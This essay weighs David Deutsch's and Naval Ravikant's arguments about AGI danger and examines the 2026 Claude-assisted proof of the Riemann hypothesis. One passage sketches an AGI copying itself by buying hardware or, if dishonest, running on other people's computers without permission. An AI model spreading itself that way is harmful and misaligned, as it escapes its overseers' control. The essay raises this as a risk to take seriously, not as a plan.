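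Many people explained what was wrong with Hitler's ideas at the time, but armies still had to stop him. Deutsch, whose mother survived the Holocaust, surely knows this. He also accepts that an AGI could be evil, and told Patel in 2022 that its range would include "being good and evil and all that". But societies use police and prisons as well as explanation to deal with dangerous people, and one human being can do only so much damage. A reader of Deep Dish commented that he would worry about any random person who gained superhuman powers. The blogger replied that he had no proof that an AGI would be no more dangerous than a human psychopath.

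Deutsch's followers can answer that morality, like physics, progresses through criticism, so a mind good at finding explanations should come to see why murder is wrong. The psychologist Lance Bush, another of the blog's readers, asked why criticism should make minds converge on moral values any more than on favourite colours. The blogger leaned towards Deutsch but said he was unsure. Even if Deutsch is right, moral progress takes time. Deutsch himself says there is no limit to the errors an AGI could make on the way, and people could not correct an error that killed everybody. In the same interview, Ravikant quoted to him the maxim that we should not destroy the means of error correction. That seems to me the best argument within Deutsch's philosophy for taking doom seriously.

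The two arguments are also in tension, because the first is that the market makes AI safe by rewarding obedience, and the second is that forcing a person to obey is wrong and likely to end in rebellion. If a company's training produced a person, that person would have been created under the kind of pressure to obey that Deutsch warns about, and without a reliable test for AGI, the company might not know it had created a person.

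### Superintelligence, speed and numbers

Ravikant told Deutsch on the Naval podcast in January 2024 that leading AI researchers expected AGI in five to ten years. Five to ten years after that, they expected a superintelligence, a computer that would keep rewriting itself to become cleverer. Deutsch again appealed to universality to deny that a superintelligence could exist. He argued that people could break down whatever it was doing into elementary computing steps and build those back up into an explanation they could follow. An AGI might improve itself, he said, but no more reliably than humans do. Ravikant still held the same view in February 2026.

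The step from universal computers to universal explainers is open to doubt. If the argument is right, people could eventually understand an AGI's plans, but they might not do so in time. A chess beginner can follow a grandmaster's winning combination when someone explains it after the game, but by then the beginner has lost. A commenter in the forum discussion *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* objected that quantitative limits amount to qualitative ones in this case.

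Deutsch answered that people could use the same technology to speed up their own thinking. Patel doubted that anyone could expand a human brain so easily. His objection is serious, because an AGI could move to a faster machine as soon as one was available, while nobody knows how to speed up a brain to match. People might catch up eventually, but a lot could happen before then.

Ben Chugg and Vaden Masrani, the hosts of the podcast Increments, argued with the Deep Dish author about how much an AGI's speed would matter, and the author published part of the exchange. Masrani thought that a person with a laptop already thinks at the speed of silicon, so the big leap came with the computer and an AGI would add little. He also pointed out that experiments take time. To find out why we sleep, for example, which nobody knows, even a very fast thinker would have to recruit volunteers and build apparatus.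 Chugg agreed about experiments but said that people still do most creative thinking in their heads. He expected that a second Earth whose inhabitants had silicon brains would quickly diverge from ours.

Deep Dish sided with Chugg, for a reason that Popper's admirers should find hard to reject because it follows from their own theory. In that theory, much of the work of creating knowledge is guessing and criticising before anyone runs an experiment. Deutsch's engineer, for example, rejected paper wings on the drive to work. An AGI that had read every book could reject many bad ideas in an afternoon, and would need a laboratory only to test the few that survived.

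Patel also wrote an essay, "Contra David Deutsch on AI". According to the notes for *Universality and IQ*, a podcast episode about the dispute, the essay is really a defence of IQ theory against admirers of Deutsch who think that universality refutes it. Hall, one of those admirers, argues that universal explainers are all equally intelligent, meaning that they have the same capacity to learn. In his interview with Deutsch, Patel said that the IQ scores of identical twins raised in different families have a correlation of 0.8. Deutsch replied that adults might treat such twins alike in ways that nobody has thought to measure. The dispute matters more for education than for the danger from an AGI, because even if Hall is right that everyone has the same capacity to learn, a mind that learned a thousand times faster would still have an enormous advantage.

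In February 2024, Ravikant asked Deutsch on the Naval podcast what would happen if someone copied a mind a billion times, and whether there could be nearly infinite people running on silicon. Deutsch said that people who imagine this forget the cost of hardware. If an AGI copies itself within one computer, each copy gets half the memory and half the processing time. If it copies itself to another computer, somebody has to buy that computer. A joke can spread quickly to a billion people because it uses a tiny fraction of a dollar's worth of each person's memory, but an AGI would need far more, and would want resources for whatever problems interested it. Deutsch said the world has billions of computers, not sextillions. He expected more people and more creativity, but no explosion.

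This argument rules out infinitely many copies, but a billion would be enough to worry about. An AGI that earned more than its computer cost could buy a second computer for a copy, which could then do the same, so the population could keep doubling until chips or paid work ran short. Each copy would also start with everything the original knew, whereas a human child needs years of schooling. A dishonest AGI would not even have to pay for hardware, since criminals already run their programs on other people's computers. Deutsch told Ferriss that he didn't think an AGI would require very much computing power. If he is right, copies will be cheap, and his argument from the cost of hardware is much weaker.

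### Threats from outside

In the January 2024 conversation, Hall asked Deutsch about threats to civilisation. Deutsch said he couldn't take any outside threat seriously, including dictators, terrorists, AIs and AGIs. He hoped that the first AGIs would belong to the culture of the Enlightenment and improve it. He thought that only its own mistakes, if they were bad enough, could bring that civilisation down. He mainly had in mind the fashion for hating it, but he saw no sign of a collapse. He gave the example of the Oxford Union, a student debating society, which voted in the 1930s that it would not fight for king and country. Soon afterwards, Oxford students flew in the Battle of Britain. His mother told him she had been sure the Allies would win from the day Britain and France declared war.

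She was right, but the Allies could have lost, and a critic of induction should be wary of taking comfort from one victory. It is also odd to class AGI as an outside threat, because a company inside the civilisation would build it. If the company did so carelessly, that would be the sort of mistake Deutsch says could be fatal.

Deutsch had been more accommodating about biology. In 2022, Patel asked him about research that makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Deutsch wouldn't want to stop research merely because it might discover something new, but he accepted that it could be reasonable in principle to secure the laboratories first, which he called a problem of scheduling. He doubted that a general halt would be necessary or that anyone would choose the right standard for ending it. Still, someone who shares his philosophy could use the same reasoning to argue for solving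 certain safety problems before building an AGI.

### Drones, viruses and optimism

Ravikant's worry about "unaligned humans" became more specific in *'Nothing Ever Happens' Is Over*, a May 2026 episode of Naval. He thinks weapons shape states. The rifle let a former peasant bring down a knight, and nation states arose because they could manufacture rifles and drill the men who used them. After 1945, nuclear weapons left only seven to nine truly independent countries. He said drones now threaten to extend mutually assured destruction to individuals, so that anyone who hates someone enough will be able to have them killed. Defence will be difficult, he said, because attackers can choose when to strike and concentrate their drones, while defenders have to spread theirs out.

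He also fears biological weapons. Few people used to have both the knowledge and the access to make one, but AI could increase their number enormously, just as it has increased the number of people who can produce software. He called this "a pretty scary thought". The same AIs might help design vaccines and treatments, but he thinks medical regulation will delay these until there is an emergency.

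In February he had been more relaxed about rivals using AI. If every man on a date had an AI whispering in his ear, he said, every woman would have one telling her to ignore him, and trading programs would also cancel one another out. By his account in May, drones do not cancel out like this. His argument from the market does not rule out misuse either, because an AI that is very good at doing what its user wants will also be useful to someone who wants to spread a disease. To prevent this, developers need models that refuse some orders, which is part of what alignment researchers work on.

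Ravikant said in May that he didn't know whether AGI was coming. It seemed to him that current AI was uneven and lacked a good model of the world, but he did not want to be a futurist. He didn't appeal to Deutsch when he explained why he doesn't get worked up about doom. He said that disasters are easier to imagine than progress. He argued that nobody two hundred years ago could have pictured today's jobs, and that every decade of his life has brought a new environmental catastrophe or war that was supposed to end the world. He granted that COVID could have been much worse and that a nuclear war would be terrible, but said people have to be "irrationally optimistic" because there is no other way out. Those who keep predicting doom "might be right, but it's certainly not helping matters", he said, and he wouldn't want to share a foxhole with them.

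This may be good advice about morale, but it is little help in judging how likely doom is. A disaster can be easy to imagine and also probable. The list of failed predictions is weak evidence too, especially from someone who objects when others forecast AGI from a trend. Deutsch's optimism is different. He holds that all evils are due to a lack of knowledge, so people can solve any problem the laws of physics allow them to solve. He doesn't promise that they will solve it in time, and they are more likely to if somebody points it out.

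Ravikant remains suspicious of official remedies. When Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published a framework for advanced AI in July 2026, Ravikant responded with the post *Regulatory capture by any other name tastes just as sour*, implying that established companies would bend the rules in their own favour.

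## AI's mathematical results of 2026 and the question of creativity

In January 2024 Deutsch said of systems like ChatGPT, "if they prove the Riemann conjecture, then I'm wrong." On 20 November 2026 a mathematician released a proof he had found with Anthropic's Claude. Whether this makes Deutsch wrong, and about what, depends on what he meant and on how much of the work Claude did.

### What Deutsch and Ravikant had said

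The remark comes from a discussion in the first Naval talk of 2024 about whether such systems understand mathematics. Ravikant had asked whether a model with video, touch and a robot body might learn from its surroundings as a baby does. Deutsch thought it would not. He said ChatGPT could recite an encyclopedia's definition of multiplication but wouldn't do what the definition described when told to, so it never knew what multiplication was. He expected that such programs would not prove the Riemann conjecture "or anything like it", though they might do amazing things while trying.

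Deutsch also said in that talk that people can use the failure of a bold guess to make a better one, and that existing systems could not. Ravikant complained that ChatGPT added words without adding information, and that it was bad at summarising because finding the core of a subject takes understanding.

Taken literally, Deutsch's remark is about mathematics, not personhood. He would be wrong to say that these programs learn no maths. But it is hard for him to concede only that, because his doctrine of universal explainers does not allow for a machine that understands number theory and little else.

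Ravikant was more cautious in the February 2026 episode of Naval. His co-host, Nivi, brought up the problems of Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who left hundreds of open questions, some of which AI had begun to solve. Nivi thought the models already contained the solutions and only needed prompting to produce them. Ravikant partly agreed, saying the pieces of an answer might have been scattered through the training data, in different languages and branches of mathematics, until the AI "sort of put them all together." To him, creativity means reaching an answer that nobody could have foreseen from the question and what was already known. A computer might guess until the end of time without finding it. He admitted that very few humans are creative in this sense, and that they seldom are.

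He imagined an AI going through a list of a million problems and picking out those it could solve, with a person prompting it and asking the right questions. He called that "a very limited form of creativity" and distinguished it from inventing new scientific theories that turn out to be true. "I don't think we're anywhere near that, but I ..." he said, and he doubted that more computing power would be enough without some breakthrough.

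Ravikant granted more than Deutsch had about how models learn. A model can memorise five circles, but if it has seen five billion and has little room to store them, it does better to work out pi and a general way of drawing a circle. This concession weakens the idea that the models only retrieve things. Nivi then explained that by "embedded" he meant that a program could produce the answer by turning a crank, and Ravikant rightly asked whether human brains don't do the same. If minds are programs, as Deutsch believes, every discovery anyone has made was embedded in that sense.

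At the start of the episode, Ravikant said that only people who had published risky, narrow and falsifiable forecasts of their own should judge his old ones. Deutsch's remark about the Riemann conjecture was a forecast of that kind.

### From Erdős to Riemann

In May 2026 AI disproved a conjecture of Erdős that had been open for 80 years. *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, by De Toffoli and Duede, lists this result first among the year's breakthroughs. In July AI settled the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when one polynomial transformation can undo another.

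The Riemann hypothesis is about prime numbers. Primes become rarer among larger numbers, and a formula for their average density gives an estimate of how many there are up to any number *x*. The hypothesis implies that this estimate is off by at most a constant times √*x* log *x*. Bernhard Riemann stated it in 1859 in terms of the zeta function, which extends the sum 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + … to complex values of *s*. He conjectured that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, every zero of this function lies on the line where the real part of *s* is ½. Yates (2026) points out in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that mathematicians have proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true".

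In August AI raised the share of the Riemann zeta function's zeros proved to lie on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%. This was a large advance but still far from proving the Riemann hypothesis, since even a share of 100%, in the limiting sense that mathematicians use, would allow exceptions. The system's first 650 ideas all failed, but it used the failures and eventually produced a paper of about 35 pages, along with a version that a computer could check. Using failures in this way comes close to what Deutsch had said no existing system could do, though it need not involve understanding, since a chess engine also discards moves that lose.

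Humans had a larger and more disputed share in September's result. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars. Hours earlier, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had written about the progress he and Levent Alpöge had made on it, following a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had begun. A heated argument followed about how much credit the humans and the AI each deserved.

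Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released the Riemann proof on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) confirmed the next day that the proof is correct. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library. Dozens of people compiled the code, two tools showed that it proved that exact statement, and several independent programs checked the logic.

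Alpöge had secretly planned since his student days to work on the Riemann hypothesis. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that Alpöge's timeline starts on 6 October, with an argument that OpenAI had announced. Alpöge recognised in it part of a method that Sergei Stepanov had used in the late 1960s on a version of the hypothesis with polynomials in place of whole numbers. Stepanov's method counts points on a curve by constructing a function that is zero at all of them. Suppose the function can have at most *D* zeros, counting repeated ones, and has a zero repeated *m* times at each of *N* points. Then *mN* ≤ *D*, so *N* is at most *D*/*m*, and a higher *m* gives a tighter limit.

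Mathematicians normally use calculus to get repeated zeros, but nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number. Alpöge and Claude instead used theta lifts, which carry a highly symmetric function from one group of symmetries to another. In the proof, each lift imitates the effect of repetition. Claude proposed a chain of √*X* lifts for a sum over prime powers up to *X*, so a sum up to a million would use a thousand lifts. Alpöge thought this one line would make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

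### Who supplied the ideas

A news search found no reaction to the proof from Deutsch or Ravikant. But Ravikant had already offered one defence of his view in February, when he said that an AI needs someone to ask the right questions. He called it a motorcycle for the mind, which still needs a rider. Alpöge did play that role, since he planned to combine two ideas that had worked together in a simpler setting and guided Claude to the right place to try them on the real problem.

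After that, he says, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." The later stages relied on a branch of the subject that he says he doesn't know well, and he expects to have to correct his descriptions of the parts where Claude was the expert. He has a reason to praise Claude, because he works for the company that makes it. But he had wanted to prove this theorem as a child, and few mathematicians would give away more credit than they had to.

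Deutsch made no exception in his remark for programs that had help. A doctoral student whose supervisor suggests the problem and the general approach can still have the decisive idea. The defence that Claude had help would work if Claude had only carried out calculations that Alpöge specified, but Alpöge describes it doing more than that.

Ravikant might say of this proof, as he did of the Erdős problems, that the AI put together things people already knew. Stepanov's method and theta lifts are both decades old. But Deutsch praised Darwin for giving new meanings to the existing words "natural" and "selection", and using theta lifts to imitate repeated zeros is a similar achievement. It also seems to meet Ravikant's standard of an answer that nobody could have foreseen. A sceptic could reply that square roots turn up everywhere in this subject, so √*X* was a natural guess. Alpöge himself adds,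 "what else could it be?" That might mean that the idea was obvious, or equally that it is hard to vary, which is Deutsch's mark of a good explanation.

The Riemann hypothesis is a poor example of an AI trying a million problems and solving the ones that happen to suit it. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote that people could reasonably have suspected such selection until November, but that the Riemann hypothesis was the problem most often named in advance as a warning sign. Deutsch was one of those who named it. A week before the announcement, forecasters still expected a proof in about 2035. When someone asked Claude for the chance of a proof within a 40-day period, it answered 0.05%.

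### A proof that few people understand

De Toffoli and Duede, who wrote after the announcement, argue that a proof should be intelligible, shareable, and give mathematicians insight. Traditionally, anyone with enough training could check a proof without trusting anybody else. A computer can check a formal proof without anyone understanding it, so De Toffoli and Duede think AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is an empty triumph.

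The principle predates the proof. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026), published in April, opens with the mathematician Bill Thurston's remark that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves. Deutsch would presumably agree, since he puts so much weight on explanation. Yet in 2024 he accepted that a proof would show he was wrong, and he didn't say it had to be readable. If his admirers add that condition now, they are changing the test after the result, rather like the promoter of the grass cure, who changes the dose when the cure fails.

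The first version of the proof was unreadable. Alpöge released only the Lean code because the ordinary mathematical text, which he called "slop", ran to more than 250,000 pages. Its first theorem began with the fact that a number different from ½ must be either larger or smaller than ½. This is the failing Ravikant had complained about in 2024, since a writer who understood which steps mattered would not have started there.

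Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed a shortened version of 76,000 lines that appeared on 25 November. With the help of three AI programs, he has also been writing a guide for human readers, which reached 265 pages within two days of the announcement. The guide is unfinished and relies on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove outright. On 1 December hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne talk about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. The Lean and Mathlib communities evidently think the proof contains new ideas, since they wrote that they looked forward to work explaining "the new ideas in this proof".

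Deutsch could still deny that Claude understood those ideas. Biologists can explain how a bombardier beetle squirts boiling water, but the beetle can't. Perhaps Claude is like the beetle, and the mathematicians now studying its proof are creating the explanation. This seems to me his best defence.

His own argument about campfires makes it harder to accept. A proof with one step missing proves nothing, so a very long proof looks more like a campfire than like the beetle's spray. The reply must be that the halfway stages were useful. Lean can confirm a small part of a proof on its own, and Alpöge saw in the simpler setting that his two ideas worked together. It is unclear how much of the result this explains. Lean can reject a false step, but it can't assess whether a half-finished approach is worth pursuing, so either Alpöge or Claude had to judge that.

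### Choosing the problem

Deutsch discussed a harder test with OpenAI's Sam Altman on 24 September 2025. Altman asked whether a future GPT-8 would be an AGI if it worked out quantum gravity, a theory that would reconcile quantum physics with Einstein's theory of gravity, and could tell the story of how it did so. "I think it would, yes," Deutsch replied, according to SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*. Altman's test, as The Decoder also noted, required the program to explain why it had picked that problem.

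Claude did not pick the Riemann hypothesis. It supplied part of a story by compiling the timeline in Alpöge's announcement, but Alpöge warns that some of what he took from Claude's summaries might make no sense. The proof therefore does not show that Claude is an AGI by the 2025 standard. Deutsch agreed to that standard more than a year before the proof, so he did not invent it to escape his earlier remark. The two tests are also compatible, because the first was about whether chatbots understand any mathematics and the second was about general intelligence. But again, Deutsch's philosophy makes little distinction between understanding mathematics and having general intelligence.

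Other people have since demanded more. The Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026), in *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, describes a colleague who told him, less than a week after the announcement, that AI cannot be creative because no AI has come up with a question to match the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström accuses him of moving the goalposts. He adds that the demand is almost impossible to meet for now, because a question takes years to acquire that kind of prestige and AI has been able to do independent mathematical research for less than a year. In September, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) had already complained in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* of a "shell game" in which people deny that AI will do something and then, once it has, say that nobody ever doubted it.

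Häggström's charge against his colleague is fair, but it applies less easily to Deutsch or Ravikant, whom he doesn't mention. Deutsch asked that an AI choose a problem, which is different from inventing a famous one. Andrew Wiles did not pose Fermat's Last Theorem, but he decided for himself to spend years on it. An AI that nobody had told what to do could in principle make such a decision tomorrow. In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, Braverman (2026) urges his fellow mathematicians to treat this kind of choice as their own, and to stop asking what will happen to mathematics and say what they want to happen.

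Quantum gravity would also be a harder test because of how a theory is checked. The Riemann hypothesis had an exact statement, and a computer could check whether a proof was correct. In Popper's terms, Lean provided much of the criticism, while Claude and Alpöge supplied the conjectures. No comparable check exists for a new theory of physics, and people have to work out what would count against it as they go. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at anything that people can definitely test, which would leave out a good deal of science. The proof therefore doesn't refute Ravikant's statement that AI was nowhere near inventing true scientific theories, though the statement looks less safe than it did in February.

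### Creative, but not a person

Claude did not refuse to work on number theory or demand a share of the credit. Deutsch was saying long before 2026 that he would look for disobedience, so defending his view by pointing to its absence is not an afterthought. This defence supports the conclusion that Claude isn't a person, but not the claim that only a person could be creative.

If Claude was creative in Deutsch's sense, it is a person by his definition, and Anthropic owes it full human rights. If it wasn't, a program without creativity did much of the work on the most famous problem in mathematics, and fewer things require creativity than nearly everyone had supposed. Deutsch could accept that, but he would have to give up his January 2024 remark that such a proof would be a sign of understanding.

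A simpler reading of the evidence is that a machine can have original ideas about mathematics without having any purposes of its own. Ravikant could accept this fairly easily, because he had already granted AI a limited form of creativity and denied that it is alive mainly because it wants nothing. But he would have to drop the claim that anything able to create new explanations must be a person. Deutsch would have to give up more, since he thinks that choosing one's motivations is most of thinking.
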